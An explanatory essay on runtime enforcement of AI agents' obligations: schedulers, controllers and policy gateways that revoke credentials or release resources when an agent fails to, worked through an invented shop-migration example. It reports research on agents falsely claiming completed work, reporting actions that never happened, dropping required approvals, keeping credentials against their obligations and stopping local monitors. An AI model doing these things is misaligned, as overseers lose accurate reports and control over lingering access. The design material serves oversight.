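# Meeting AI agents' obligations through trusted infrastructure

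## What it means for infrastructure to meet an agent's obligation

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may run shell commands, call cloud services, change databases or send messages, often for hours with nobody watching. Many of these actions create an obligation, which is an act that becomes due because of an earlier action or event, usually by a deadline. For example, when the job is over, an agent that took a temporary administrator password should make sure the password stops working, and an agent that rented a server should end the rental. Discharging an obligation means performing the act that is due.

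Agents do not always meet their obligations, so designers hand part of the follow-up to trusted infrastructure, which is deterministic software that can perform actions and is outside the agent's control. Examples include a scheduler that an operator runs on a separate machine and a cloud provider's timer that deletes an access key. The designer registers a fallback action with this software in advance, and the software performs it if the agent has not met the obligation in time. The agent can still do the work itself, and often should, because it may finish early or know a better time to act.

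Infrastructure meets an obligation when the required act happens by the deadline, whatever the agent does. The only exception is a waiver, an authorised release from the obligation. This standard is about outcomes, not the agent's intentions. That is enough for many obligations. For example, a security team that wants a password disabled doesn't much care what disables it. But the standard falls short when someone is owed an explanation, because explaining requires an understanding of what happened and why.

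### An invented example: moving a shop's database overnight

Suppose an online shop wants to move its customer database to a new system, and an agent does the work overnight. The agent takes an administrator credential, opens a firewall port between the old network and the new one, and puts the shop in maintenance mode so that nobody can place an order. It then rents four machines, copies the data and switches traffic to the new database. These steps leave the agent with six obligations.

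| | What the agent owes | What makes it due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Revoke the administrator credential | The agent takes the credential | Within 2 hours |
| O2 | Close the firewall port | The agent opens the port | Within 2 hours |
| O3 | Release the four machines | The agent rents them | None fixed, but the rent runs until release |
| O4 | Reopen the shop | The agent starts maintenance mode | 06:00 |
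| O5 | Tell affected customers | The migration loses orders | 09:00 |
| O6 | Explain the failure and advise whether to retry | The migration fails | None fixed |

Suppose the agent's process dies at 03:10 with half the data copied. This may not trigger an alarm, because no running service has stopped. But a credential with full rights over the customer data is still valid, the port is still open, and four machines are still running up charges. The shop will stay shut until someone wakes up and notices, and no one will tell the customers if orders have gone missing.

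### Refusing an act and performing one

Much of the software that people put around agents would not help meet an obligation, because it can only allow or refuse the agent's actions and cannot act in its place. Such a component, called a blocking monitor, sits between the agent and its tools and checks each request. This works well for prohibitions. If the rule is that customer records must never leave the company's network, the monitor refuses every request that would send them out. The rule then holds however confused or determined the agent is, provided that every route out goes through the monitor.

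An agent breaches O1 by failing to request a revocation, so a monitor that can only allow or refuse requests has nothing to refuse. The monitor could detect at the two-hour mark that no revocation has passed through it and raise an alarm, but the credential would still be valid.

A monitor could try to enforce an obligation by refusing everything else until the agent does what it owes. Méry and Merz, in *Event Systems and Access Control*, reject this reading of an obligation as too strict and prone to contradictions. Their example is a user who must change a password regularly but can do so only when logged in. If the obligation bars every other act, it also bars the login. They allow that a system might let the user log in and then permit only the password change. A monitor could apply this softer version to agents, for example by declining to rent a fifth machine until the agent releases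 one of the four it already holds. An agent that wants the fifth machine then has a reason to comply. This works only if the agent is still running and still wants something, so it would have no effect on the process that died at 03:10.

Méry and Merz propose instead to treat obligations as liveness properties, which in computer science require that something eventually happens, whereas safety properties require that something never happens. They also remark, when discussing users' rights, that a monitor can only schedule events that the underlying system already has. Trusted infrastructure avoids this difficulty because it can perform the required act itself. A scheduler with permission to call the credential service can revoke the credential at the two-hour mark without a request from the agent. Each obligation needs a separate check of whether a machine can bring about the required act,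 and do so in time.

The word "obligation" can hide the difference between the two kinds of component. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) introduces ARGUS, a framework that tracks security obligations outside the agent, so that neither a failed tool nor a new plan can remove them. This is an improvement over rules in the agent's prompt. But the obligations in ARGUS are conditions that must hold before an operation takes effect, such as a protection that must already be in place, so an agent that attempts no further operation never triggers them. When a product is said to "enforce obligations", a reviewer should ask what it does if the agent fails to act.

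### Why agents leave follow-up undone

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of omitted follow-up, in system administration. It tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, three times each, and inspected the state the agents left behind. The agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the repair worked, 80.9% of checks on whether it would survive a restart or a reapplied configuration, and 38.9% of checks on cleanup. All 18 combinations missed some cleanup, including the one with the best overall score.

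All 486 cleanup checks come from two tasks, and Gao and colleagues warn against reading the cleanup figure as a general rate. In one task, drawn from a real incident at a university computing centre, the agent had to repair a mismatch of identity keys and close the incident. Agents often got the service working, but only 1 of the 54 checks on the incident marker passed. In the other task, which concerned leftover packages and altered scheduler limits, 188 of 432 checks passed. The agents never saw the grading criteria, so part of the shortfall may come from duties that nobody had spelled out to them. Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to agents that stop at a visible sign of success without checking what remains. In the migration, that sign would be traffic flowing to the new database, with O1, O2 and O3 all still open.

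The evidence that such an agent falsely believes it has finished is indirect, because researchers can measure only what agents claim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' final reports on file reviews with the record of their tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file wholly unread, even though the test counted a file as touched if the agent had received a single line unique to it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misleadingly claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The files fit within every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so lack of room does not explain the result. Whatever the agent believes, its statement that it has revoked the credential gives a designer poor evidence that the credential is gone.

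Agents can also fail to meet an obligation because they forget it. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight models on what psychologists call prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. Over a simulated week, each agent had to carry on with daily activities while watching for the moment to act on deferred tasks. Agents were scored on F1, which here penalises both missed acts and acts at the wrong time. The best of eight set-ups averaged 65.1% across the models, and GPT-5.4, the strongest model in that set-up, reached 79.1%. No set-up scored above 50% on tasks that were assigned on one day and due on another, or on tasks whose time or content changed along the way. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes helped with some tasks, but false alarms across the eight models rose from 199 to 489, and the average score fell slightly below that of an agent with no reminders.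 The models are no longer the strongest available and several are small, so the figures probably overstate how much a current frontier agent forgets.

In one group of runs in *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, agents received feedback that named a day for following up. They followed up before the deadline in all 225 eligible cases, 200 of which reached the intended outcome. Missed follow-ups occurred when agents had to recognise for themselves that it was time to resume. In 28 of 122 cases that involved several parties, agents completed every step of the procedure but still missed the required outcome. Infrastructure can fail in the same way, because a fallback action can run without meeting the obligation.

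An obligation can also weaken as it passes from one agent to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a vendor summary that nobody may send until a security review approves it. Later in the chain, the missing approval becomes "a formality" to be completed afterwards, and the instruction is to send the summary. Every agent in the chain has acknowledged the requirement, but none still treats it as binding.

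Sometimes the agent will not be running when it is due to act. A chatbot that promises a reminder for tomorrow morning does not, in most deployments, run again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave such requests to four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters that had no tools and no information about their own runtime. In 45.9% of replies, the models either promised something that nothing in the system could carry out or reported an action that had never happened. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4% of replies, although it also served as the judge. When given a scheduler, the small models still failed to make the scheduling call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. Telling the models how their runtime worked cut failures by nearly half when they had no tools but made no difference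 when they had a scheduler. Having the model rewrite a faulty reply worked better, but this only made the reply more honest and did not provide the reminder.

Better models will shrink several of these numbers, and the gap between 45.9% and 4.4% suggests that some have already shrunk. Other causes of failure have little to do with the quality of the model. A process that has crashed cannot call a tool. An agent that has used up its budget of time, money or context stops even if its work is unfinished. In InfraBench the limit was typically 30 minutes, after which the agent could change nothing more. People also halt agents from outside, but this does not halt whatever the agent has already set going. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could install packages, execute arbitrary commands and modify their own configuration. An agent with such powers may have started a background process or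 a recurring job that keeps running after its owner stops the agent. In the shop example, an operator who rightly stops a misbehaving agent at 02:00 also stops the only party that was going to reopen the shop by 06:00.

Finally, an agent may remember the obligation and be able to discharge it, but do something else, perhaps because it judges that the credential will be useful for one more task. Tang and colleagues cite experiments by Shi and others in which language models broke public promises when they gained by doing so. These experiments show that an agent's promise is no guarantee, even when keeping it is easy, but they used strategic settings quite different from server maintenance and do not yield a rate that a designer could apply to O1.

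Software that is not an agent cleans up only if somebody writes the step that releases the resource and ties it to the end of the work. *ThunderAgent* (2026) examines systems that serve many agent workflows at once, and finds that disk use grew in step with the number of workflows processed until it exceeded capacity. The orchestrating software never reclaimed the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which finished workflows had run, because nobody had written that step, not because an agent forgot to do it.

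### An early complete design: Law-Governed Interaction

*Law-Governed Interaction* (Minsky and Ungureanu, 2000) describes a way to coordinate independent programs that have no reason to trust one another. It includes a worked-out design for software that acts when an agent stops responding. An agent can be any program, or a person using a web interface. The paper's agents are not language models, but the design is useful now because it assumes nothing about how an agent behaves.

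Each agent sends and receives all its regulated messages through a trusted controller, which runs as a separate process. The controller keeps a record about its agent, called the control state, which the agent cannot read or change directly. All the controllers in a group carry the same set of rules, called the law. When an event occurs, such as the agent sending a message or one arriving for it, the controller looks up what the law prescribes for that event given the current control state. It then carries out the prescribed operations as one indivisible unit. These may include forwarding, altering, or dropping the message, or updating the control state.

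Minsky and Ungureanu's running example is a database whose clients must not overload it. Each client has a query budget. A query goes through only if the budget is above zero, and each query reduces it by one. A blocking monitor could enforce these rules. But a client might receive a large budget and leave it unused while others have too little, and the rules can't correct this because they apply only when there is a message to handle. Minsky and Ungureanu describe the law up to this point as "purely reactive", meaning that it cannot initiate any action.

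They therefore add a timer, in the form of two operations and one event:

- `imposeObligation(type, dt)` starts a countdown of `dt` seconds for an obligation of the named type, and the controller notes it in the control state.
- `obligationDue(type)` is the event that occurs when the countdown ends. The law prescribes what the controller does then. Minsky and Ungureanu call this the sanction, though it need not be a punishment; it is what designers would now call the fallback action.
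- `repealObligation(type)` cancels every pending obligation of that type before it comes due.

A client that issues no query for 10 seconds must return its budget to the regulator, the agent that hands out budgets. When a client receives budget, its controller imposes an obligation named `returnBudget`, due in 10 seconds. When the client sends a query and has budget left, the controller repeals any pending `returnBudget`, imposes a new one due in another 10 seconds, subtracts one unit from the budget and forwards the query. If the obligation comes due and the budget is not zero, the controller sends all the remaining budget to the regulator and sets the client's budget to zero.

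Suppose a client receives 5 units at second 0, with a deadline of second 10. At second 4 it sends a query, which leaves 4 units and moves the deadline to second 14. It crashes at second 5. Nothing more happens until second 14, when `obligationDue(returnBudget)` occurs at the controller, which returns the 4 units. The controller does this without the client, and would do the same if the client were running but unwilling to return them.

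The scheme works because the controller can carry out both parts of the required act. The budget is a number in the control state, which the controller can access, and the controller can send the message that returns it. Minsky and Ungureanu contrast this with deontic logic, the formal study of duty and permission, which lets one reason about what an agent must do but provides no means of getting it done. Their scheme governs only the messages that agents exchange, not their internal behaviour.

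O1 fits the pattern fairly easily. When the credential service issues the credential, the agent's controller imposes `revokeCredential` with a countdown of 7,200 seconds. If the service confirms that the credential was revoked before then, the controller repeals the obligation. Otherwise, it sends the service a revocation order after two hours. The agent cannot call `repealObligation`, since the controller executes that operation only where the law prescribes it, so deciding which events justify repeal is a serious design decision. O6 does not fit the pattern, because the controller could send a message at a fixed time but would have no content to put in it.

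The arrangement also depends on the agent having no other way to get what it needs. In Minsky and Ungureanu's scheme, communicating under the law is voluntary, and an agent does so because the service it needs accepts only messages sent that way. In the migration, a controller can release the four machines only if it has a record of them, and it will have no record of a machine that the agent rented through another account.

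The fallback itself can fail, and Minsky and Ungureanu handle failed operations with another event, the exception. If a message carrying budget cannot reach its destination, the controller restores the sender's budget and notifies the sender, so the budget is not lost. They do not discuss a problem this creates for the 10-second rule. Suppose the regulator is unreachable at second 14. The controller's attempt to return the 4 units fails, the exception rule gives them back to the crashed client, and no rule starts a new countdown. The units then sit idle until the client sends another query or receives more budget. Another `imposeObligation` in the exception rule would fix this. The mistake is easy to make, so a designer who copies the pattern for credentials should check for it.

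Minsky and Ungureanu limit the paper to inadvertent violations, those caused by a bug or by ignorance of the law, and leave malicious ones to two 1998 papers. They indicate that handling malicious violations requires certified controllers, digitally signed messages, and controllers that run somewhere other than on the agent's own machine. Running the controller elsewhere is important because agents that maintain infrastructure often hold administrator rights on the machines they work on, as those in InfraBench did, and an agent with such rights could simply stop a controller on the same machine. Minsky and Ungureanu estimate that remote controllers add about 200% to the delivery time of a message over a wide-area network, compared with about 2% for a controller on the agent's machine, but this delay hardly matters for an obligation with a two-hour deadline.

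## Writing down what the agent owes

The controller in Minsky and Ungureanu's design can return an idle query budget because somebody wrote the rule beforehand, including what starts the countdown, how long it runs and where the budget goes. A designer has to write down similar details for everything an agent may come to owe. Each obligation gets a record with seven fields:

- the trigger, which is the action or event that makes the obligation due
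- the act
- the act's parameters, such as which credential or which machine
- the deadline
- the evidence that counts as discharge
- the person who may grant a waiver
- the fallback action

Requirements engineers already write rules in a similar form. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses a language whose rules have the form "when [trigger] then [response] within [time]", with "unless" for exceptions and "otherwise" for a fallback. Under one rule, a robot that helps patients dress must start within 10 minutes of a request unless the curtains are open. The language interprets its rules against a trace of events, which either includes the response or does not. With an agent, somebody has to find out whether the response happened, so the record also needs a field for evidence.

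### From a task to a list of records

The designer starts with the tools the agent can call and asks what each one leaves behind after a successful call. In the migration, the credential tool leaves a working credential (O1), the firewall tool an open port (O2), the rental tool a running machine (O3) and the maintenance switch a closed shop (O4). The tools are a better starting point than the agent's plan, because the agent may change its plan overnight but cannot call a tool it does not have. This method doesn't work for a general tool such as a command shell, whose calls can leave almost anything behind. The designer then has to replace it with narrower tools or accept an incomplete list of obligations.

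Some obligations arise from events that don't appear as tool calls, such as lost orders (O5) and a failed migration (O6). The infrastructure needs its own way to detect these events. A script could compare the order numbers in the two databases, and a timer could mark the migration as failed if the new database is not serving traffic by 05:00.

Every record needs a deadline, even when the task does not supply one. An obligation without a deadline can never be violated under the formal definitions of obligation states in *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025), so it would never trigger a fallback. O3 and O6 had no fixed deadline, so the designer has to choose one for each, here 07:00 for O3 and 10:00 for O6.

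A language model can draft the list from the task description and the company's policies, but a person should check it for omissions. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 14 tasks, and the best model found 77 of the 81 requirements that the researchers had marked.

The completed records for the migration could look like this:

| | Trigger | Act and parameters | Deadline | Evidence of discharge | Who may waive it | Fallback action |
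|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | The credential service issues the credential | Revoke the credential with this ID | 2 hours after issue | The service lists the ID as revoked | Security officer on duty | Order the service to revoke the ID |
| O2 | The firewall opens the port | Close the port by removing this firewall rule | 2 hours after opening | The rule is gone and a test connection fails | Security officer on duty | Delete the rule |
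| O3 | The cloud provider starts a machine | Release the machine with this ID (one record per machine) | 07:00 | The provider's inventory no longer shows the machine | Owner of the cloud budget | Release the machine by its ID |
| O4 | The shop enters maintenance mode | Reopen this shop | 06:00 | A test order from outside succeeds | Shop manager | End maintenance mode |
| O5 | The comparison of databases finds missing orders | Tell each customer on this list | 09:00 | The mail service reports delivery to each address | Head of customer service | Send a prepared notice |
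| O6 | The migration fails | Explain the failure to the engineering lead and advise whether to retry | 10:00 | The lead confirms receipt of a usable explanation | Engineering lead | Send the logs to the engineer on call |

The fallback column is a first draft. The designer still has to check that a machine can perform each entry and that the result would be safe. For example, reopening a shop on a half-copied database might not be safe. The fallback for O6 gets the logs to someone who can write the explanation, but it doesn't meet the obligation.

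The designer should also check the records against one another. Feng and colleagues' tool looks for rules that conflict, repeat one another, leave a concern uncovered or restrict the system so much that it cannot do its job. Teams that used it on 233 rules, written for nine case studies, found 62 problems. O2 may be too restrictive. If the copying takes three hours, a fallback that closes the port after two will interrupt it, so the designer needs a longer deadline or a way to authorise an extension.

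### The life of a record

A record is in one of five states:

- Pending: the obligation is due, and the infrastructure has no evidence of discharge yet. Every record starts here.
- Fulfilled: evidence shows that the act happened by the deadline.
- Violated: the deadline has passed without evidence of discharge.
- Waived: the person named in the record has granted a waiver.
- Expired: the obligation has lapsed because there is nothing left to do. For example, the gateway may have opened a record for a fourth machine that the cloud provider then failed to supply.

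The fallback has to start early enough to finish before the deadline, or the record will enter the violated state while the fallback is still running. For O1, the scheduler might order the revocation ten minutes before the deadline.

Other systems divide the states differently. Akaichi and colleagues define no state for a waived obligation, and they call an obligation expired whenever its deadline has passed, even if somebody met it on time. In their hospital example, a doctor has 12 hours to sign a report and signs it after two, and the next day's compliance report labels the obligation both fulfilled and expired. A reviewer who finds "expired" in a product's log should therefore check whether anything is still due.

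Obligations also need a rule for acts performed late. Under Akaichi and colleagues' written definition, an obligation is violated if the deadline has passed and the act has not happened, so performing the act late would end the violation. Their algorithm, however, counts a late act as a violation. The algorithm's rule is more useful for the migration. If the credential stays valid for three hours, the record should continue to show a violation after the credential is revoked, along with the time of revocation. The act is still owed after the deadline, since a live credential is still dangerous.

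### Why the gateway opens the record

A designer could give the agent a tool for registering its own obligations, but an agent can forget to use the tool just as it can forget to revoke a credential. When Tang and colleagues gave small models a scheduler, the models sometimes failed to call it. An agent that intends to keep a credential also has a reason not to register the obligation to revoke it.

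The tool gateway, the software that all the agent's tool calls pass through, can open the record instead. When the agent requests the administrator credential, the gateway checks that the policy permits the request, opens the O1 record, and then forwards the request. If the gateway cannot open the record, it refuses the request. The credential has no ID until the service replies, so the gateway first stores its own reference and adds the ID afterwards. A crash between these steps could leave a credential without a complete record, so storing the record safely needs a separate technique.

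This arrangement covers O1 to O4. For O5 and O6, the script or timer that detects the event has to open the record.

### AgenticRei: obligations attached to permissions

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe a gateway that works much like this. Their system, AgenticRei, uses Rei, a policy language based on deontic logic that can express permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. A dispensation releases an agent from an obligation under stated conditions, so it is a waiver that the designer writes in advance. AgenticRei handles each action in three steps:

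1. Extract. The software intercepts a tool call, or a message to another agent, and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. It works from the structured call, not from the model's text. It also discards any credentials from issuers that the policy does not trust.
2. Evaluate. A policy engine outside the language model looks up the applicable rules and permits or prohibits the action. If no rule applies, or the engine fails or takes too long, the answer is a refusal. A permission can carry an obligation, which the engine returns with its decision.
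3. Apply. The software either lets the action run or returns a message about the policy violation. If the permission carried an obligation, the software adds the text of the obligation to the tool's result.

In one example, an agent may install software on a managed machine but must notify the chief information security officer. A component called the ObligationManager registers this obligation with a deadline before the agent receives the result of the installation. If the obligation is still unmet at the deadline, the ObligationManager calls an escalation function.

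AgenticRei therefore solves the problem of the forgotten registration, but it still relies on the agent to fulfil the obligation. If a designer used it for O1, the agent would receive the credential together with a reminder to revoke it. After the crash at 03:10 the reminder would be useless, and the credential would remain valid at least until the escalation. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that discharge depends on the agent's behaviour, which their system can only track and audit, and say they are working on automating discharge. An operator could make the escalation function a fallback action by connecting it to the credential service, but the paper does not describe this.

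The payments example shows why the deadline needs its own field. A permitted high-value payment creates an obligation to file a report with the US authorities within 15 days, and a dispensation removes the obligation if the other party is exempt. The printed policy states the 15 days only in a comment for human readers, so software cannot start a countdown unless something first extracts the number.

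AgenticRei is a prototype. It checks credentials by matching the issuer's name and does not yet verify signatures. Joshi and colleagues have not yet connected it to production agent software. They report that a decision takes less than 10 milliseconds on a single machine, but they do not measure how often agents fulfill the obligations they receive.

### What other policy languages provide

Joshi and colleagues argue that commonly used policy engines cannot express obligations. Their main examples are Cedar and Rego, two languages for authorisation policies; Rego is the language of the Open Policy Agent engine. They say that a policy writer using either language would have to write a separate rule to check whether the required event had occurred, and link that rule to the original permission by hand.

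The current documentation supports their claim about Cedar. A Cedar policy consists of an effect (permit or forbid), a scope, optional conditions and optional annotations. The engine's response contains the decision, the policies that determined it and details of any errors, but has no field for a duty. Annotations offer a partial workaround. They don't affect the decision, but other software can read them, so a designer could annotate the policy that permits access to the credential with "revoke within 2 hours". The gateway could then find the annotation through the list of determining policies and open a record. The designer would still have to build the countdown, the states and the fallback.

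XACML, an older access-control standard from the standards body OASIS, has obligations, though Joshi and colleagues' abstract also places it among the systems that only permit or prohibit. Their own discussion of related work shows that the abstract's claim is too strong. XACML's obligations, however, are instructions to the enforcement point, the software that carries out the access decision. In OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor, an obligation likewise names an operation for the enforcement point to perform in conjunction with enforcing the decision. In *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a 2012 discussion on OASIS's users' mailing list, one participant quotes a draft of version 3.0 that requires the enforcement point to deny access unless it understands and can discharge every obligation.

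XACML suits the migration better than AgenticRei in one respect, because the duty falls on trusted software and not on the agent. But an XACML obligation accompanies the access decision, whereas the revocation is due two hours later, and Joshi and colleagues note that XACML does not track an obligation over its life. A designer could still use an XACML obligation to open the record, with a policy that permits access to the credential on condition that the gateway creates an O1 record. If the gateway could not create one, it would have to deny access. The designer would have to test that the gateway does this, because the component that makes the decision cannot tell whether the enforcement point complied, according to another message in the OASIS discussion.

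ODRL, a rights language from the World Wide Web Consortium, includes duties, but Joshi and colleagues say it does not specify how to enforce or track them. Akaichi and colleagues add that it lacks an official formal semantics, so it is unclear how software should reason about start times and deadlines. They also criticise Rei for having no obligation states, a gap that AgenticRei's manager partly fills. None of these languages supplies the whole record, so a designer can keep whichever one the company already uses and add the missing parts.

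### Why the agent's word is not evidence

A record moves to fulfilled only when evidence arrives, and the agent's own statement that it has finished should not count as evidence. Smyth and colleagues found overclaiming in file reviews, and Li and colleagues measured it on SkillsBench, 87 tasks in which agents use tools to produce files and other outputs. On average across seven models, agents passed the official tests on 61.1% of tasks and failed but claimed completion on 32.8%. The second figure may be too low, because Li and colleagues say that every valid run ended with an accepted claim of completion. If so, the two percentages should add up to 100 for each model, but they do for only three of the seven.

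SpecHarness separates doing the work from recording it as done. It turns the task's instructions into obligations and keeps them in a ledger that the agent cannot change. The agent may propose an action, a repair or the end of the task. Trusted software then inspects the result, for example by opening the file the agent was supposed to create, and a validator bound to that obligation returns "passed", "failed" or "error". A pass or a failure is recorded in the ledger, while an error leaves it unchanged. The agent gets feedback and can try again, but the task can end only when every mandatory obligation has a current pass.

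With SpecHarness, the average pass rate rose to 73.1%, and the share of tasks wrongly accepted fell to 12.8%. The comparison is with an unaided agent, so some of the improvement comes from the extra feedback and chances to repair. A further test with GPT-5.6 Sol gives some idea of what the ledger contributes. SpecHarness wrongly accepted 6.9% of that model's tasks, while a version without the ledger's authority over completion wrongly accepted 25.3%, although its pass rate was only 3.5 percentage points lower. Li and colleagues caution that the two versions were not matched for computation. Across the seven models, the full system used about 1.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the unaided agent and took about 1.2 times as long, excluding the preparation of the obligations.

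SpecHarness can withhold acceptance from an agent that has not revoked the credential, but it cannot revoke the credential. In trusted infrastructure, the scheduler can rely on SpecHarness's ledger to decide whether the fallback is still needed. The scheduler should treat an "error" as no evidence. If the credential service does not answer the query about O1, the scheduler should order the revocation anyway, since revoking a credential twice does no harm.

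Evidence can also go out of date. If the agent closes the firewall port at 02:00, a check confirms it, and the agent reopens the port at 02:30 to copy a missed table, the earlier check no longer shows that the port is closed. SpecHarness stores with each result the versions of everything the result depended on. If any of them changes, the result doesn't count until the validator runs again. Li and colleagues made 248 deliberate changes of this kind. Outdated evidence remained usable after all of them without the version check, and after none with it. For O2, the gateway should either open a new record when the agent reopens the port or return the old one to pending.

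A validator can also be wrong, and a strict but unreliable one blocks good work. Li and colleagues let a validator block a task only if its criterion was deterministic and it gave the expected answer on satisfied cases, deliberate violations, missing inputs and failures of the service it relied on. Of 278 candidate validators for SkillsBench, 250 qualified. When they dropped this requirement in the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, wrong acceptances fell from 6.9% to 5.7%, but the share of the unaided agent's successes that the system preserved also fell, from 96.8% to 90.3%. A designer can test O1's check the same way, using a live credential, a revoked one and an unreachable credential service.

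For O5, the designer has to decide what "tell" means. In the OASIS discussion, a participant points out that an obligation to send an email could be met when the message is queued, when it is sent, or when a signed acknowledgement comes back. Each meaning calls for different evidence. The table requires a delivery report for each address, which is stronger evidence than a queued message but doesn't show that the customer read it. For the notice to the security officer, Joshi and colleagues propose that the officer's system issue a signed digital receipt, which the infrastructure could store with the obligation.

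No deterministic check can establish that an explanation of the failure is correct and useful. SpecHarness would treat O6 as advice to the agent and would not make completion depend on it. In the migration, the engineering lead has to read the explanation and confirm that it is good enough.

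## Checking that a machine can perform the obligation

Before building any of the draft fallbacks, the designer needs to know whether trusted infrastructure could guarantee each obligation whatever the agent does. Runtime enforcement, the study of software that watches a running system and corrects it, provides a way to test this. The answer depends on how the obligation is written and which events the software can control.

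### Why an obligation needs a deadline

The test treats a run of the system as a trace, a list of events with their times. A rule divides traces into those that comply and those that don't. Méry and Merz classed obligations as liveness properties, and the standard definitions, which go back to Alpern and Schneider, show when that is right. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it reaches a point after which no later events could make it comply. A rule is a liveness property if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still comply.

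"Revoke the credential eventually" is a liveness property. An agent that has left the credential valid for a year could still comply by revoking it tomorrow. The rule therefore never requires action at any particular moment, and software that always waits one more minute could wait forever. For this reason WhyEnf, a tool that Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024) present in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, will cause a future event only if there is a finite time limit. The 07:00 deadline for O3 sets such a limit, but it also means the infrastructure will release machines at 07:00 that the agent might have released at 07:10.

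"Revoke the credential within 120 minutes" is a safety property because once 120 minutes pass with the credential still valid, the violation can't be undone, even though the credential must still be revoked.

### Why a blocking monitor still fails

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised the rules that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system's execution. These monitors see each action just before it happens and stop the system if the action would break the rule. Every rule they can enforce is a safety property, but Schneider pointed out that they cannot enforce some safety properties. Even if a deadline makes O1 a safety property, a blocking monitor may still be unable to enforce it.

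*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) works out which policies a monitor can enforce. It separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Clock ticks are in the second group because a monitor cannot stop time. In the paper's example, a delivery must follow every request within three time units. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the trace still complies, so the monitor has no reason to intervene. A fourth tick then breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent it.

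They contrast this with a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the clock ticks, but it can refuse every login until enough ticks have passed. In general, a blocking monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an event that the monitor could have refused. O1 fails this test because it is violated when the clock passes 120 minutes, and the monitor can't stop the clock. Shutting down the agent at minute 119 would not help, because the credential would stay valid.

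The software therefore has to add events as well as refuse them. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes monitors that can insert actions into a program's run. The software also needs something like Minsky and Ungureanu's timer, so that it can act when no event arrives. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) covers enforcers that cause and suppress actions in real time, but only in reaction to events that the system reports. A proactive enforcer, such as WhyEnf, can also issue a command before each tick of the clock.

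### Observable, suppressable and causable events

An enforcer's power over a system depends on three properties of events, which Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) explain in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*:

- An event is observable if the system reports it to the enforcer.
- An event is suppressable if the enforcer can instruct the system not to carry out the action.
- An event is causable if the enforcer can instruct the system to carry out the action.

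These properties depend on how engineers built the system. Issuing a credential is suppressable if the credential tool always asks the gateway first. Revoking one is causable if the credential service has a command to revoke a particular credential and the scheduler has permission to use it. Hublet and colleagues consider working code the most convincing proof that a system has the properties its designer claims. For O1, the designer could issue a test credential and revoke it from the scheduler's own account.

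The reports matter as much as the commands. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, Hublet, Basin and colleagues make developers responsible for making sure each action reports the right event. If the firewall reports "port closed" when it has only queued the change, the enforcer will stop enforcing O2 before the port is closed.

The enforcer also needs the ID of the credential it must revoke, because WhyEnf accepts a rule like O1 only if the values to act on appear in the rule itself or in events up to that point. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) presents EnfGuard, a later tool that can also compute values. One of its example rules builds the text of an alert that names a data centre whose servers have rebooted too often. The same feature could put an order number into O5's prepared notice.

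### Tracing O1 minute by minute

Both tools read rules in metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means that the logic has operators such as "always" and "eventually", "metric" that these can carry time limits, and "first-order" that rules can contain variables, such as a credential's ID. With minutes as the unit, O1 becomes:

`ALWAYS (FORALL c. issued(c) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,120] revoked(c))`

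In words: at all times, for every credential c, if the service issues c, then a revocation of c follows within 120 minutes.

Suppose the service issues credential C7 at 01:30 and the agent's process dies at 03:10. The enforcer checks the rule whenever an event arrives and before every tick:

| Time | Event | Minutes left | Enforcer's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:30 | The service issues C7 | 120 | None |
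| 01:31 | None | 119 | None |
| 03:10 | The agent's process dies | 20 | None |
| 03:29 | None | 1 | None |
| 03:30 | None | 0 | Revoke C7 |

At each step the enforcer computes what remains of the obligation. At 01:31 the remaining obligation is "revoke C7 within 119 minutes", and since the agent can still do this, the enforcer issues no command. At 03:30 it is "revoke C7 within 0 minutes", so the enforcer can no longer wait. It does not need to detect that the agent has stopped running. If the agent had revoked C7 at 02:40, the obligation would have been met and the enforcer would have done nothing at 03:30. The "always" part of the rule stays in force, so a new credential would start a new countdown.

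Hublet and colleagues trace WhyEnf in the same way on a data-protection rule. When a user asks for deletion on day 10 and the limit is 30 days, WhyEnf issues the deletion command on day 40.

The guarantee holds only if the interval between ticks is longer than the sum of the time the system needs to report events and carry out commands, twice the communication time, and the enforcer's computing time. If, in the worst case, the credential service needs 5 seconds, a message takes 1 second each way and the enforcer needs 0.1 seconds, the total is 7.1 seconds, well within a one-minute tick. The guarantee also depends on the system obeying every command. If the credential service is down at 03:30, revocation is not causable then and the proof no longer applies. Writing 110 instead of 120 in the formula would help, because it gives the scheduler the ten-minute margin suggested earlier and therefore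 time to retry.

### Perform, refuse or watch

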